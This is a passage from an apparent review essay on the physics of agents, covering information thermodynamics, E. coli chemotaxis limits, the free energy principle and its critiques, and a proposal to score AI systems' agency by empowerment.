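Information can also be turned into work at the same rate. In 1929 Leo Szilard imagined a box containing a single gas molecule. A "demon" slides a partition into the middle, finds out which side the molecule is on, and lets the molecule push the partition away and lift a weight. The molecule takes kT ln 2 of heat from its surroundings, all of which becomes work. This would break the second law if nothing else changed, but the demon now has a one-bit record, which it must erase to keep repeating the process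 indefinitely. Erasing the record takes at least as much work as the demon gained. *Stochastic thermodynamics, fluctuation theorems, and molecular machines* (2012) explains that the ordinary second law holds once this work is included.

Real measurements contain errors. Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, found the most work that anyone can extract by measuring a system and acting on the result:

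W ≤ −ΔF + kT ln 2 × I

Here I is the mutual information, in bits, between the system and the result. ΔF is the change in the system's free energy, the energy it could release as work at constant temperature. Variational free energy, used in the free energy principle, is a different quantity. In Szilard's engine ΔF is zero over a full cycle. If the demon's instrument shows the correct side three times in four, it supplies about 0.19 bits, and the demon can extract at most 5.4 × 10^−22 joules per cycle on average. The original proof assumed that the feedback was a reversible quantum process, and *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) derives limits on work without that assumption.

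Shoichi Toyabe, Masaki Sano and colleagues tested the idea in 2010 with a tiny plastic bead in water. An electric field gave the bead an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, and random knocks from water molecules moved it up and down the steps. Whenever the bead moved up, the equipment switched the field to block its way back. The bead climbed, gaining more free energy than the work the field did on it. At best, the apparatus gained about 28 per cent of the free energy its information allowed. The experiment also confirmed an equality from which the Sagawa–Ueda bound follows.

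### Memory that predicts nothing

A memory may record things that are of no use for predicting what comes next. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, showed that such a memory wastes energy. They considered a system in state sₜ that responds to a changing signal xₜ. At each step the signal changes, which does work on the system, and then the system adjusts to the new signal. They defined two quantities:

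- Memory, I_mem = I(sₜ; xₜ), is the information that the system's state carries about the present signal.
- Predictive information, I_pred = I(sₜ; xₜ₊₁), is the information that the same state carries about the next signal.

Still and colleagues called the difference "useless nostalgia". They proved that it equals the average work lost for good while the signal changes, apart from a conversion factor:

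W_lost = kT ln 2 × (I_mem − I_pred)

The system can also lose free energy as it adjusts, so the total loss over a run is at least kT ln 2 times the total nostalgia.

For example, suppose a molecule has two forms, L and R, and the signal is also L or R. The form that matches the signal has 2.2 kT less energy than the other. After adjusting, the molecule therefore matches the signal 90 per cent of the time. The signal then switches with probability 0.25, so the molecule matches the new signal with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, which is 0.7. These probabilities give a memory of 0.53 bits and predictive information of 0.12 bits. The nostalgia is the difference, 0.41 bits, which dissipates 0.29 kT, or about 1.2 × 10^−21 joules at 300 kelvin.

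Adding up the energies gives the same answer. The change of signal raises the chance of a mismatch from 10 to 30 per cent, which takes 0.44 kT of work (0.2 × 2.2 kT). A suitable device could still recover 0.15 kT of this, but the other 0.29 kT is already lost. If the molecule simply adjusts to the new signal, the 0.15 kT is lost as well.

If the signal never switched, the molecule would lose no energy. If it switched half the time, the memory would predict nothing, and all 0.53 bits would be nostalgia. If it switched every time, the next signal would always be the opposite of the present one, so the molecule's state would predict the next signal as well as it records the present one, and the nostalgia would be zero. The molecule would still lose about 1.8 kT per step as it adjusts, because it cannot exploit the pattern. So a memory that fails to predict always wastes energy, but one that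 predicts well may waste it too.

How close the loss comes to the minimum depends on how fast the signal changes. In *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, Quenneville and Sivak (2018) found that in simple models nostalgia accounts for the whole loss when the signal changes very slowly. In the example above, it accounts for 98 per cent of the loss if the signal switches once in a hundred steps, and 65 per cent if it switches once in four. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) finds a similar minimum loss for systems that generate patterns. These systems lose energy by remembering and then discarding facts about the past that never affect the pattern's future.

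Still and colleagues concluded that any system with a memory has to be predictive to reach maximum energy efficiency. This may help to explain why organisms predict, but it is not specific to agents, since it applies just as well to a compass needle in a changing magnetic field. The proof also assumes that the system does not affect the signal, whereas agents act on their surroundings. A bacterium, for example, changes its sugar readings by swimming. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) identifies a further assumption, that the sensor's free energy falls whenever the sensor adjusts. A sensor that runs on fuel need not satisfy it.

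### Why action points towards the future

The laws of mechanics do not distinguish past from future, so a film of two billiard balls colliding looks just as lawful when it runs backwards. Yet people can choose tomorrow's breakfast and not yesterday's. Rovelli's *Agency in Physics* (2020) traces this difference to the growth of entropy.

He starts from the idea that describing something as an agent means ignoring some of the physical causes of its behaviour. To someone who studies the Moon's surface, a meteorite is an "external agent", because its earlier history doesn't matter. A person deciding whether to open a door is an "independent agent", because their inner workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. This offers a way to resolve Biehl's dilemma about agents in a world of fixed laws. Many arrangements of atoms fit the same large-scale past, and they can lead to different large-scale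 futures. The large-scale description therefore leaves a choice open, even if the exact arrangement of atoms determines the outcome.

That still does not explain why the possibilities branch towards the future. Rovelli's model consists of a hot body, the "agent", and a colder "world" made of N separate parts with equal energies. Now and then the agent touches one part at random, and heat Q usually flows into that part. Before the contact all the parts are alike, and afterwards one is warmer for a while. The contact selects one of N possible futures from a single large-scale past, which produces log₂ N bits of information. If the agent and the world were at the same temperature, heat would be equally likely to flow either way, and the process would have no direction in time.

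Rovelli argues that the increase in entropy has to pay for the information:

k ln 2 × log₂ N < Q/T_world − Q/T_agent

Suppose the world has eight parts at 300 kelvin and the agent is at 330 kelvin. To choose one part, which takes three bits, the agent must give up more than 9.5 × 10^−20 joules of heat. Rovelli supports this inequality by arguing briefly that the information must come from somewhere and that entropy is the only available source. Landauer's bound has a more detailed, step-by-step derivation.

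The model gives a plausible reason why agents affect only the future, but it doesn't distinguish agents from hot stones, because its agent has no goal and touches parts of the world at random. The inequality also doesn't apply to a chess program, because the program's rules fix its move and so, as Rovelli says, the choice itself produces no entropy. His explanation also requires that the universe began with low entropy, which is a starting condition and not a law of motion. Ordinary thermodynamics needs the same condition, so this weakness isn't specific to a physics of agents, but anyone who defends the derivation claim has to count that condition as part of the physics.

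### Information that keeps a system going

Mutual information alone does not distinguish agents from other systems. Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed counting only the information that helps a system keep existing, which they call semantic information. They identify it by scrambling the correlations between systems and their surroundings, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the systems become less able to keep existing.

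Swapping rocks between fields would barely change how many crumble to dust within a year. A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy from warm water, but if it were moved to any other stretch of warm ocean under cool air, it would be doing just as well an hour later. A bird that remembers where it hid food, however, would be more likely to starve if it were moved to another forest, because its memories would no longer match the hiding places.

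Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated a small world with five places in a row. One place contains food, and the agent starts in the middle, knowing where the food is. It therefore has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information about the food's location. But the agent can eat food one place away without moving, so it doesn't need to know whether the food is in place 2, 3 or 4. Scrambling the distinctions among these three places does the agent no harm and leaves 1.37 bits, so about 60 per cent of its information is semantic.

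They measured survival by entropy, because a living body can occupy only a tiny fraction of the arrangements open to its atoms. Scrambling all of the agent's information left its entropy 22.1 bits higher after five steps. Acquiring 2.32 bits takes at least as much work as lowering entropy by 2.32 bits, so the information kept entropy down by about 9.5 times as much as that minimum work could have done directly. The ratio can be far larger. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger that contains a million joules and lies in one of two places. Acquiring one bit about its position takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at 300 kelvin and gains the agent half a million joules on average.

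Information can also have negative value. A mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it would survive better if someone scrambled its readings. Negative value gives a physical meaning to using information badly, which mutual information alone does not.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, and that researchers might find agents by searching for the boundaries and timescales that give the highest scores. They have not done this search. The test would exclude a chess program, as would the definition by Barandiaran and his co-authors. It also gives the wrong score to agents with goals other than survival. A honeybee that stings an intruder usually dies, so its information about the intruder would have a negative value even though the bee used it to defend the hive.

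The researcher also has to choose how to measure survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that low entropy is an imperfect measure, since a human who turned into a rhinoceros would still have low entropy. They reply that a measure of existence, unlike an ordinary goal, makes sense for any physical system, and that nearly every goal requires the system to keep existing, but the bee is an exception.

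### How much a bacterium knows

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information real *Escherichia coli* bacteria get as they swim towards a chemical attractant. The relevant signal is how fast the concentration rises or falls along a cell's path. But the cell's own swimming causes these changes, so its movements would be correlated with them even if it could not detect the chemical. Mattingly and colleagues therefore counted only the information that flows from the concentration to CheA, a receptor-attached enzyme that influences when the cell tumbles.

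They combined three measurements:

- The signal: they tracked cells in a uniform solution to find out how the concentration would vary for a cell swimming in a gentle gradient.
- The response: they fixed cells to glass, raised and lowered the concentration by 10 per cent, and followed the enzyme's activity through light from two fluorescent proteins, in 442 cells.
- The noise: they recorded how the activity fluctuated at a constant concentration, in 262 cells.

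The information rate was 0.22 × g² bits per second, where g is the steepness of the gradient, roughly the fraction by which the concentration changes per millimetre. In the gradients tested, g ran from 0.1 to 0.4, so the rate was between about 0.002 and 0.035 bits per second, with a typical value of 0.01. About once a second, a cell decides whether to tumble, and it would need a full bit each time to be sure whether it was swimming up or down the gradient. At the typical rate it gets about 0.01 bits, which is the information in a guess that is right 56 per cent of the time.

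Mattingly and colleagues also derived a limit on how fast a cell can climb with so little information:

v/v₀ ≤ F × √(ln 2 × İ / 12D)

Here v is the average speed up the gradient, v₀ is the swimming speed, İ is the information rate in bits per second, and D describes how quickly random knocks turn the cell. F is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how often and how sharply the cell tumbles, and was 0.53 for a typical cell. A cell that receives 0.01 bits per second can climb at no more than about 6 per cent of its swimming speed. This maximum speed is proportional to the square root of the information rate, so a quarter of the rate still allows half the speed.

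Cells tracked in real gradients climbed at about 66 per cent of the maximum speed that their information rate allows. This limit applies to any cell that alternates straight runs with random turns in a shallow gradient, whatever molecules it uses. Observing a cell that climbed faster could count against the limit, though biologists would probably first suspect the model of swimming or the measurement of information.

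*E. coli* makes good use of the little it knows, but it captures only a small fraction of the information available from the molecules that reach its surface. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that the random arrival of these molecules limits what a cell can sense, and that bacteria come close to this limit. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, calculated how much an ideal cell could learn from the arrivals. In very shallow gradients, real cells captured at most about 1.4 per cent of that information. In the steepest gradient they captured up to 10 per cent, mainly because the extra steepness gave the ideal cell little more information. Most of the loss came from noise in the cell's own signalling.

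They suggest several possible reasons. The cell has to work across a wide range of concentrations and detect many chemicals, it may often meet gradients so steep that a poor sensor is enough, and a better sensor might use more energy than its benefits justify. In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, a commentary on the published version of this work, Endres (2026) finds the study compelling but notes that it relies mainly on information theory rather than independent simulations of the chemistry. He adds that cells may not need more information. In the group's simulations, an ideal cell climbed gradients only a few times faster.

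### The cell's energy budget

At 0.01 bits per second, the Landauer minimum for the bacterium's information is about 3 × 10^−23 watts. Cells power most of their work with the molecule ATP. Still and colleagues put the energy from one ATP molecule at about 0.5 electronvolts, or 8 × 10^−20 joules. At the Landauer minimum, that is enough for about 28 bits, or more than 45 minutes of sensing. A growing *E. coli* cell uses, very roughly, a million or more ATP molecules every second. Even pushing a sphere of its size through water at its swimming speed takes about 10^−17 watts, some 300,000 times the Landauer minimum for sensing.

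So Landauer's bound does not explain why *E. coli* senses so poorly. Energy may still be part of the explanation, because sensing uses far more energy than the minimum. CheA uses an ATP molecule each time it passes on a signal, and Mattingly and colleagues cite recent arguments that amplifying the signal also consumes energy. Thermodynamic limits matter more for single molecular machines. An example from Still and colleagues is the rotary enzyme F1-ATPase, which can turn against a load close to the maximum its fuel allows.

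### What the bounds leave open

Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's bound, and no agent can run indefinitely on information about surroundings at a single temperature. These limits constrain agents but leave their design open. A bacterium and a computer are both subject to Landauer's bound, yet they are built quite differently. Similarly, the second law sets the highest efficiency of a heat engine but doesn't determine whether people will build locomotives or ships.

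These results are good evidence for a modest form of the derivation claim, because some statements that are true of all agents follow from physics. But most of these statements are also true of compass needles and Szilard's box, so they give less support to the law claim, which needs statements about what agents in particular have in common. The speed limit for bacteria comes closer to such a statement because it connects what an agent senses with how well it reaches a goal, but it covers only one way of swimming. The *E. coli* experiments also support the measurability claim by showing that researchers can measure the information a living agent uses, once they have decided which signal matters to it.

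Physics determines neither that decision nor the goal. The mutant that swims away from food uses at least as much energy per bit as a normal cell, and the same speed limit applies to its retreat. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure distinguishes the two cells only because they chose survival as the standard.

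## The free energy principle as a physics of agents

Thermodynamics limits what agents can do but does not determine their goals. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to derive goals from physics too, and his free energy principle is the most ambitious attempt so far to establish the derivation claim. He starts from the fact that living things keep returning to a narrow range of states. A human body, for example, stays close to 37°C in summer and winter. Friston argues that anything that persists in this way behaves as if it were predicting its surroundings and acting to make its predictions come true. On this view, a system's goals are the states it usually occupies.

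The principle began in the 2000s as a theory of the brain. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston (2019) attempts to extend it into a theory of every "thing" that is statistically distinguishable from other things, from quantum particles to large everyday objects.

Active inference is a family of models of agents built on the free energy principle. A modeller specifies what an agent expects and prefers, and the modelled agent picks the actions with the lowest expected free energy. These models could be useful even if the principle is wrong. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that mistakes in the derivation from physics do not affect models that assume an agent of this kind. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts a rat's choices well does not show that physics makes rats behave that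 way.

### The derivation in three blocks of metal

The argument begins with a system whose state z changes partly by rule and partly at random:

dz/dt = f(z) + ω

Here f is the average rate of change from each state, and ω is random noise. The system has to settle into a steady state, in which z keeps changing but the probability p(z) of finding the system in each state stays the same. The "surprise" of a state is −ln p(z), which is large when the state is improbable. One can then write the average rate of change as

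f(z) = (Q − Γ) ∇[−ln p(z)]

where ∇ gives the direction and steepness in which surprise increases. Γ is the strength of the noise, and its part of the formula pushes the system towards more probable states. Q describes the solenoidal flow, which carries the system around among equally probable states, much as stirring carries tea around a cup.

Three small blocks of metal in a row make a simple example. Let y, b and x be the temperatures of the outer, middle and inner blocks, in degrees above room temperature. Neighbouring blocks exchange heat, the two end blocks also lose heat to the room, and every block receives small random amounts of heat. In convenient units, with Γ = 1 for each block:

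dy/dt = −y + b/2 + noise

db/dt = −b + y/2 + x/2 + noise

dx/dt = −x + b/2 + noise

In the steady state, p(y,b,x) is proportional to exp[−(y² + b² + x² − yb − bx)/2], and there is no solenoidal flow.

The next ingredient is a Markov blanket, a term from the statistics of networks. A set of variables b is a Markov blanket between the inside x and the outside y if

p(y,x | b) = p(y | b) p(x | b)

In other words, once we know b, learning about the inside gives us no more information about the outside. The temperatures of the outer and inner blocks have a correlation of 1/3, because heat passes between them through the middle block. But if we look only at moments when the middle block is at, say, 2 degrees, the correlation is zero, so the middle block is a Markov blanket. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not influence, and active states, which the outside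 does not influence. In this example, the middle block stands in for both.

The blanket lets us interpret the inside as a set of beliefs about the outside. For a given b, the inner and outer blocks have the same most likely temperature, b/2, even though they never touch. We can therefore interpret an inner temperature of 1 degree as the belief that the outer block is at about 1 degree, or more exactly as a normal distribution over the outer block's temperature with mean 1 and variance 1.

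Variational free energy, a quantity from statistics, measures how good such a belief is. For a belief q about the outside,

F = −ln p(b) + D_KL[q(y) ‖ p(y | b)]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from the correct distribution and is zero only if the two are the same, so F is never less than the surprise of the blanket state. For the blocks, F = −ln p(b) + (x − b/2)²/2. Suppose the middle block is at 2 degrees and the inner block at 3. The inner block's "belief" is that the outer block is at about 3 degrees, when the best estimate is 1, so F exceeds the surprise by 2. The slope of F with respect to x is 3 − 1 = 2, and by the third equation the inner block cools at exactly that rate on average, as if it were correcting a mistake about the outer block.

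Under the principle, active states, such as those of an animal's muscles, also change in the direction that lowers F, by changing what the senses receive. For example, someone who is cold can walk to a fire and reach a comfortable skin temperature, which is less surprising than a freezing one. Friston calls this gathering evidence for one's own existence.

The blocks meet the requirements of the argument, which is a problem for treating it as a theory of agents. Under the principle, the inner block counts as making inferences, but the ordinary law of cooling gives the same equation without any reference to beliefs, and by most of the tests of agency a block of metal has no meaningful goal. A physics of agents would need something more to distinguish the blocks from a bacterium.

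### Gaps in the proof

Biehl and colleagues examined the version of the argument that Friston published in 2013, which defined the blanket by requiring that inside and outside never influence each other directly. Later versions defined it by probabilities, as above. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other. In one of their counterexamples, four variables represent the outside, the senses, the actions and the inside. Each returns to zero at the same rate, and the only influences between them are those the 2013 version allows, each with a strength of −2/3. The inside and outside still have a partial correlation of about 0.15 when the sensory and active variables are held fixed. This is possible because the blanket's present state does not contain all the information about its past, so an earlier disturbance can leave the inside and outside correlated.

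Biehl and colleagues also disproved the central lemma of the 2013 argument, which claimed that there is always a belief that depends only on the internal state and for which the system's flow reduces free energy. The blocks illustrate the difficulty. When the middle block is at 2 degrees, the inner block averages 1 degree, but about a third of the time it is more than a degree away from that average. A belief that depends only on the inner block's temperature is then wrong. They also showed that even when a suitable belief exists, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct distribution. The 2013 argument therefore did not justify its conclusion that internal states appear to perform Bayesian inference.

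Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that some of these observations were correct but "none confound the FEP". They restricted the principle to systems that meet both conditions and acknowledged that early versions had not made this explicit. In the newer versions, the belief also belongs to the average internal state for each blanket state, so for the blocks it is b/2 and no longer x.

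Biehl and colleagues consider this a different theory, to which their disproof does not apply, but they have another objection. Anyone can calculate b/2 from the middle block alone, so the average inner temperature contains no information about the outer block that the middle block lacks. It is then unclear why we should say that the inside holds the belief.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) asked how many systems meet the conditions. They studied linear systems with weak influences between the parts, the simplest kind that can stay out of equilibrium, as living things do. Most combinations of influences did not meet the conditions. To remove the solenoidal flows that the derivation forbids, they had to cut some connections and make the remaining influences equally strong in both directions. But living things often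 interact very unequally with their surroundings, as when sunlight affects an eye that has no effect on the Sun.

Suppose we change the blocks so that the outer one still warms the middle one, but the middle one no longer affects the outer one. The middle block is then no longer an exact Markov blanket, because the outer and inner temperatures have a correlation of about −0.065 once we fix the middle one. If every influence were a tenth instead of a half, the correlation would be about −0.0025. Weakly connected systems may therefore have good approximate blankets, and a defender of the principle could reasonably settle for those. Nobody has established how poor the approximation can be before talk of beliefs becomes misleading.

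Biehl and colleagues also found that a strict version of the conditions forces the four sets of variables into a row, so that the senses cannot affect the inside directly and the actions cannot affect the outside directly. This is odd for senses and actions. Suppose we split the middle block into a sensory block and an active block, each at its own temperature. The inner block's typical temperature now depends only on the active block, and the outer block's only on the sensory block. The same inner temperature then goes with many outer ones, so there is no longer a map from inside to outside. Aguilera and colleagues show that the map exists in many linear systems if the inside and the outside each have at least as many variables as the blanket.

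They consider another gap more serious, because it remains even in systems that meet the conditions. The derivation relates free energy to the average rate of change of a state, taken over all occasions with the same blanket state, and then uses this rate to describe how the average state changes. In the original three-block example, the belief b/2 rises from 1 to 2 degrees when the middle block warms from 2 to 4. But the inner block's average rate of change is zero over all the moments when the middle block is at 2 degrees, and also over all those when it is at 4, so this rate does not reflect the change in belief.

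In another example from Aguilera and colleagues, a system spirals towards a resting point while the averaged flow points away from it. They compare the principle to the claim that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one animal will do next. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, replied that the calculations were accurate but did not undermine the principle.

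The conditions also fail for more obvious reasons. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* notes that no organism is in a true steady state, since organisms age and die. X-rays and gravity act on neurons without passing through the senses, so the boundary of the body is not an exact Markov blanket. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) lists flames and organisms with moving boundaries as further difficult cases, and acknowledges that the steady-state version covers only objects that interact weakly or sparsely with their surroundings.

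The same paper points to a reformulation that addresses several of these objections by using whole histories instead of states at one moment. If the inside never acts directly on the senses, the outside never acts directly on the active states, and separate random noise affects each part, then the probability of a complete history splits into one factor that does not depend on the inside and another that does not depend on the outside. If the two sides start out independent, they remain independent once we know the full history of the senses and actions. This result does not require a steady state, and it allows influences to be stronger in one direction than in the other. The reformulation improves the mathematics, but it also makes the blanket easier to find in things that are not agents, such as a thermometer in a glass of water.

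### From things to agents

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ask what separates people from particles. They divide the world into external events, the agent's observations and the states that the agent controls. They say this division describes a particle in a warm fluid as well as it describes a person. To distinguish agents from particles, they assume that an agent is "precise", meaning that a detailed enough description of external events determines everything the agent observes and does. They justify this by saying that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics. For mathematical convenience, they also assume that the possible histories can be listed one by one, but they expect to be able to remove this assumption.

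With these assumptions, they derive a formula for how probable a future course of action a is, given the agent's history h:

−log P(a | h) = D_KL[P(e | a,h) ‖ P(e | h)] + E[H(o | e,h)]

The right-hand side is the expected free energy. Its first term, risk, compares the external events that would follow from the action with those the agent prefers. The second, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about observations that would remain if one knew the external events. Actions with a lower total are more probable. Da Costa and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with someone who has lost their keys at night and looks first under a streetlight, where it is easy to see whether the keys are there.

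Much of the formula's apparent explanation of why agents both pursue goals and explore comes from its labels. P(e | h) is the probability of external events given the history, and Da Costa and colleagues interpret it as the agent's preferences. Suppose a farmer takes an umbrella exactly when it rains, which happens on 30 per cent of days. The improbability of taking the umbrella is log₂(1/0.3), or 1.74 bits. Rain is certain on umbrella days and has a probability of 0.3 overall, so the risk is also 1.74 bits and the formula holds. But a puddle that forms exactly when it rains satisfies the same formula with the same numbers. Interpreting P(e | h) as preferences also implies that the farmer prefers dry weather by 7 to 3, even if the farmer is desperate for rain.

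If external events determine everything a precise agent observes, knowing those events leaves no uncertainty about its observations. The ambiguity term is then zero for every agent to which the derivation strictly applies, so the derivation does not explain why people look under streetlights. Agents in active inference models are curious instead because the modeller gives them an imperfect picture of the world, in which some observations are more informative than others.

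These models produce sensible behaviour. Da Costa and colleagues describe a T-shaped maze in which one upper arm gives 1,000 dollars per step and the other takes 1,000 dollars away. A cue in the bottom arm shows which upper arm pays. The agent has two moves. If it visits the cue first, it is certain to end with 1,000 dollars. If it guesses an arm first, it ends with either 2,000 dollars or nothing, which also averages 1,000. An agent that maximises only its average winnings has no reason to prefer the cue, but the active inference agent goes to the cue, as most people would.

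But rival models can do the same. Da Costa and colleagues show that an ordinary reward-maximising agent behaves identically after two tiny changes to its rewards, a one-dollar penalty for staying in the middle and a loss of 1,001 dollars instead of 1,000. They fairly object that choosing such adjustments by hand becomes impractical in complicated environments. They also show that any reward-based learning method that meets their assumptions can be rewritten as active inference. This makes active inference a useful common language for comparing models, but it also means that behaviour alone will rarely show that an agent uses active inference.

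### What could count against it

The philosophical critics doubt that the mathematics describes anything in nature. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term "Markov blanket", which they name after the computer scientist Judea Pearl and after Friston. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a model that researchers use to work out which variables are irrelevant to which others. A Friston blanket is a real boundary between an organism and the world. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that researchers often find a Pearl blanket and then draw conclusions about a Friston blanket. For example, the senses may form a blanket around the brain in a model that leaves out X-rays but not in one that includes them, although the brain is the same in both.

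*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a commentary on their article, argues for a continuum between the two uses instead of a sharp division. That seems right for some boundaries. A cell membrane limits which molecules get in, so a model that places a blanket there will work for many purposes. But the evidence that the membrane is a real boundary comes from its chemistry, and a blanket in a model would not have been enough to establish it.

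Mel Andrews, in *The math is not the territory*, argues that the principle is a mathematical structure with no empirical content until someone interprets it as a model of a particular system. Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright observe that different people describe the principle as a postulate, a natural law, an imperative and an unfalsifiable principle. An organism could disobey an imperative, and an observation could refute a natural law, but a theorem can't be disobeyed or refuted by observation.

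Friston largely accepts Andrews's description. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that critics consider active inference unfalsifiable because its predictions are too similar to those of other theories, and that Friston has answered that the principle is a mathematical construct, for which falsifiability is not a clear goal. The principle's defenders often compare it to the principle of least action. To use least action, a physicist writes down a formula for a particular system, called a Lagrangian, and derives from it how the system will move. The *Mathematical Walkthrough* notes that this works even for laws of physics that do not hold in our universe. A failed prediction counts against the Lagrangian, and a failed prediction from an active inference model would likewise count against the beliefs and preferences that the modeller chose.

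The comparison is reasonable, but it gives the free energy principle more credit than it has earned. Physicists trust least action because short Lagrangians have given them exact and often surprising predictions about light, planets and particles. A principle that no single experiment can refute may still deserve to be abandoned, and several findings would be good reasons to abandon this one:

- Mathematicians might find that its conclusions do not follow from its conditions, as Biehl and colleagues did for the 2013 version.
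- Measurements might show that organisms and other clear cases of agents do not have even approximate blankets of the required kind.
- Models built with it might keep predicting behaviour less accurately than rival models with the same number of adjustable quantities.

The last of these is the most practical to investigate, and it requires experiments for which the rival accounts predict different results. The derivation claim would also require the successful models to derive an agent's goals from the physics of the system, whereas most modellers now choose the agent's preferences themselves.

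### A test on neurons in a dish

Takuya Isomura, Kiyoshi Kotani, Yasuhiko Jimbo and Friston published the best-known experimental test of the principle in 2023, calling it an experimental validation. They grew neurons from the cortex of rats on a plate of electrodes and stimulated them with patterns from two hidden sources, each randomly on or off. Half of the 32 stimulating electrodes usually followed the first source and occasionally the second, and the other half did the reverse. No electrode followed only one source, so a neuron could track a source reliably only by combining signals from many electrodes.

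Over repeated sessions, many neurons came to respond mainly to one source or the other. Jimbo's group had already seen this kind of learning in earlier cultures, and the new work added a numerical prediction. The team started from a standard neural network model, in which each neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs and connections strengthen when neurons are active together. They showed that this model is equivalent to one that minimises variational free energy. Connection strengths correspond to beliefs about how the sources produce the stimuli, and the neurons' excitability corresponds to prior beliefs about how often each source is on.

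The researchers used early recordings to estimate the quantities in the model, then calculated how the connections should change as free energy fell. The later responses and estimated connection strengths followed the predicted course. In some cultures, the researchers used drugs to make the neurons more or less excitable, and both kinds of drug disrupted learning, as the model predicted for a network with distorted prior beliefs.

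The experiment tested a specific claim about how these cultures learn, because its results could have contradicted the model. The connections might have changed in a direction that raised the calculated free energy, or the neurons' learning might have followed a different course from the predicted one.

The experiment is much weaker evidence for the free energy principle, because a rival description makes the same predictions. The model of the network is mathematically equivalent to the model of inference, so someone using only the ordinary equations for neurons and connections, with no mention of beliefs, would have calculated the same learning curves. In the 1940s the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, and other learning rules based on this idea can also separate mixed signals. Many theories would also predict that drugs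 that upset the balance of excitation and inhibition interfere with learning. To support the principle in particular, an experimenter would need a case in which free energy minimisation and a plausible rival predict different courses of learning.

The stimuli also did not depend on the neurons' responses, so the neurons could learn about the sources but could not act on them, and an agent has to do both. Later work has connected cultured neurons and active inference programs to bodies and games, which bears more directly on agency.

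### A proposal for profiling AI systems

In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston, propose using these models to measure the agency of AI systems. They take the idea from psychiatry, where researchers fit a model to a patient's choices and look for the settings that explain the symptoms. For AI, they want to know how far a system acts on its own beliefs and desires, whether its actions follow rationally from its model of the world, and whether an observer can trace the actions back to those internal states.

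As a numerical measure they use empowerment, which is the largest amount of mutual information that an agent's choice of action could have with what it observes next:

empowerment = max I(A; O)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions A, and O is the next observation. If four actions lead to four different observations, empowerment is 2 bits. If they all lead to the same observation, empowerment is zero, because the agent's choice does not affect what it will see.

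Wilson and colleagues tested the measure on a simplified T-maze in which an agent can go left, right or to a cue. One arm contains cheese and the other a shock, and an agent that enters either arm stays there. At the start, left and right look the same to the agent because each offers an even chance of cheese. It therefore has only two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit, which they call intermediate agency. If it enters an arm, nothing it does will change what it observes, so its empowerment falls to zero, which they call low agency. If it visits the cue first, it learns where the cheese is, so all three actions now have different expected results. Its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which they call high agency.

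The calculations show how gathering information can increase an agent's control. But all three scores are for the same agent at different points in the maze, so they measure its situation at least as much as the agent itself. A person locked in a room has fewer options but isn't less of an agent in any ordinary sense. Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the options matter to the agent. A machine with 32 buttons that each switch on a differently coloured light would score 5 bits whether or not it preferred some colours to others.

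Wilson and colleagues discuss a version of the measure that accounts for the agent's preferences, but it gives an even stranger result. An agent that always wants cheese always makes the same choices, so its empowerment is zero throughout. The score also depends on how the researcher describes the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, observations include the agent's position, the reward and the cue, and empowerment is already at its maximum before the first move. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only observations the agent has preferences about, which would require knowing the preferences first. They set the agent's beliefs and preferences in the maze by hand, but a large language model has no labelled list of either, so a researcher would have to infer them from its behaviour or internal activity before calculating a score.

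They also propose matching controls to the scores, with physical restraints for systems at zero and social or normative influence for those at the top. The maze did not test this proposal, since it contained no controls. Relying on the scores this way may also be risky, because an AI system's empowerment could rise from zero to the maximum as soon as someone gave it new tools.

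## Theorems about what capable agents must contain, and their tests

The free energy principle is an attempt to derive the behaviour of agents from the fact that they persist. Other researchers start from the fact that some agents are good at what they do. If they can prove that any system that does a certain job well must have a certain internal structure, they can look for that structure in bacteria, people and computer programs.

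A prediction about what a capable agent must contain combines a theorem, which no experiment can refute, with the assumption that some real system meets the theorem's conditions. If the system lacks the predicted structure, it does not meet those conditions.

The conditions in these theorems concern how well a system performs, regardless of what it is made of, so the theorems could support the law claim without supporting the derivation claim.

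### Regulators and models

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. For Conant and Ashby, the best regulators make the outcome vary as little as possible, and a regulator is a model if it behaves like a simplified copy of the system. Suppose a regulator heats a room when it is cold or cool, and cools it when it is hot. Its two responses are then a simplified copy of the room's three states.

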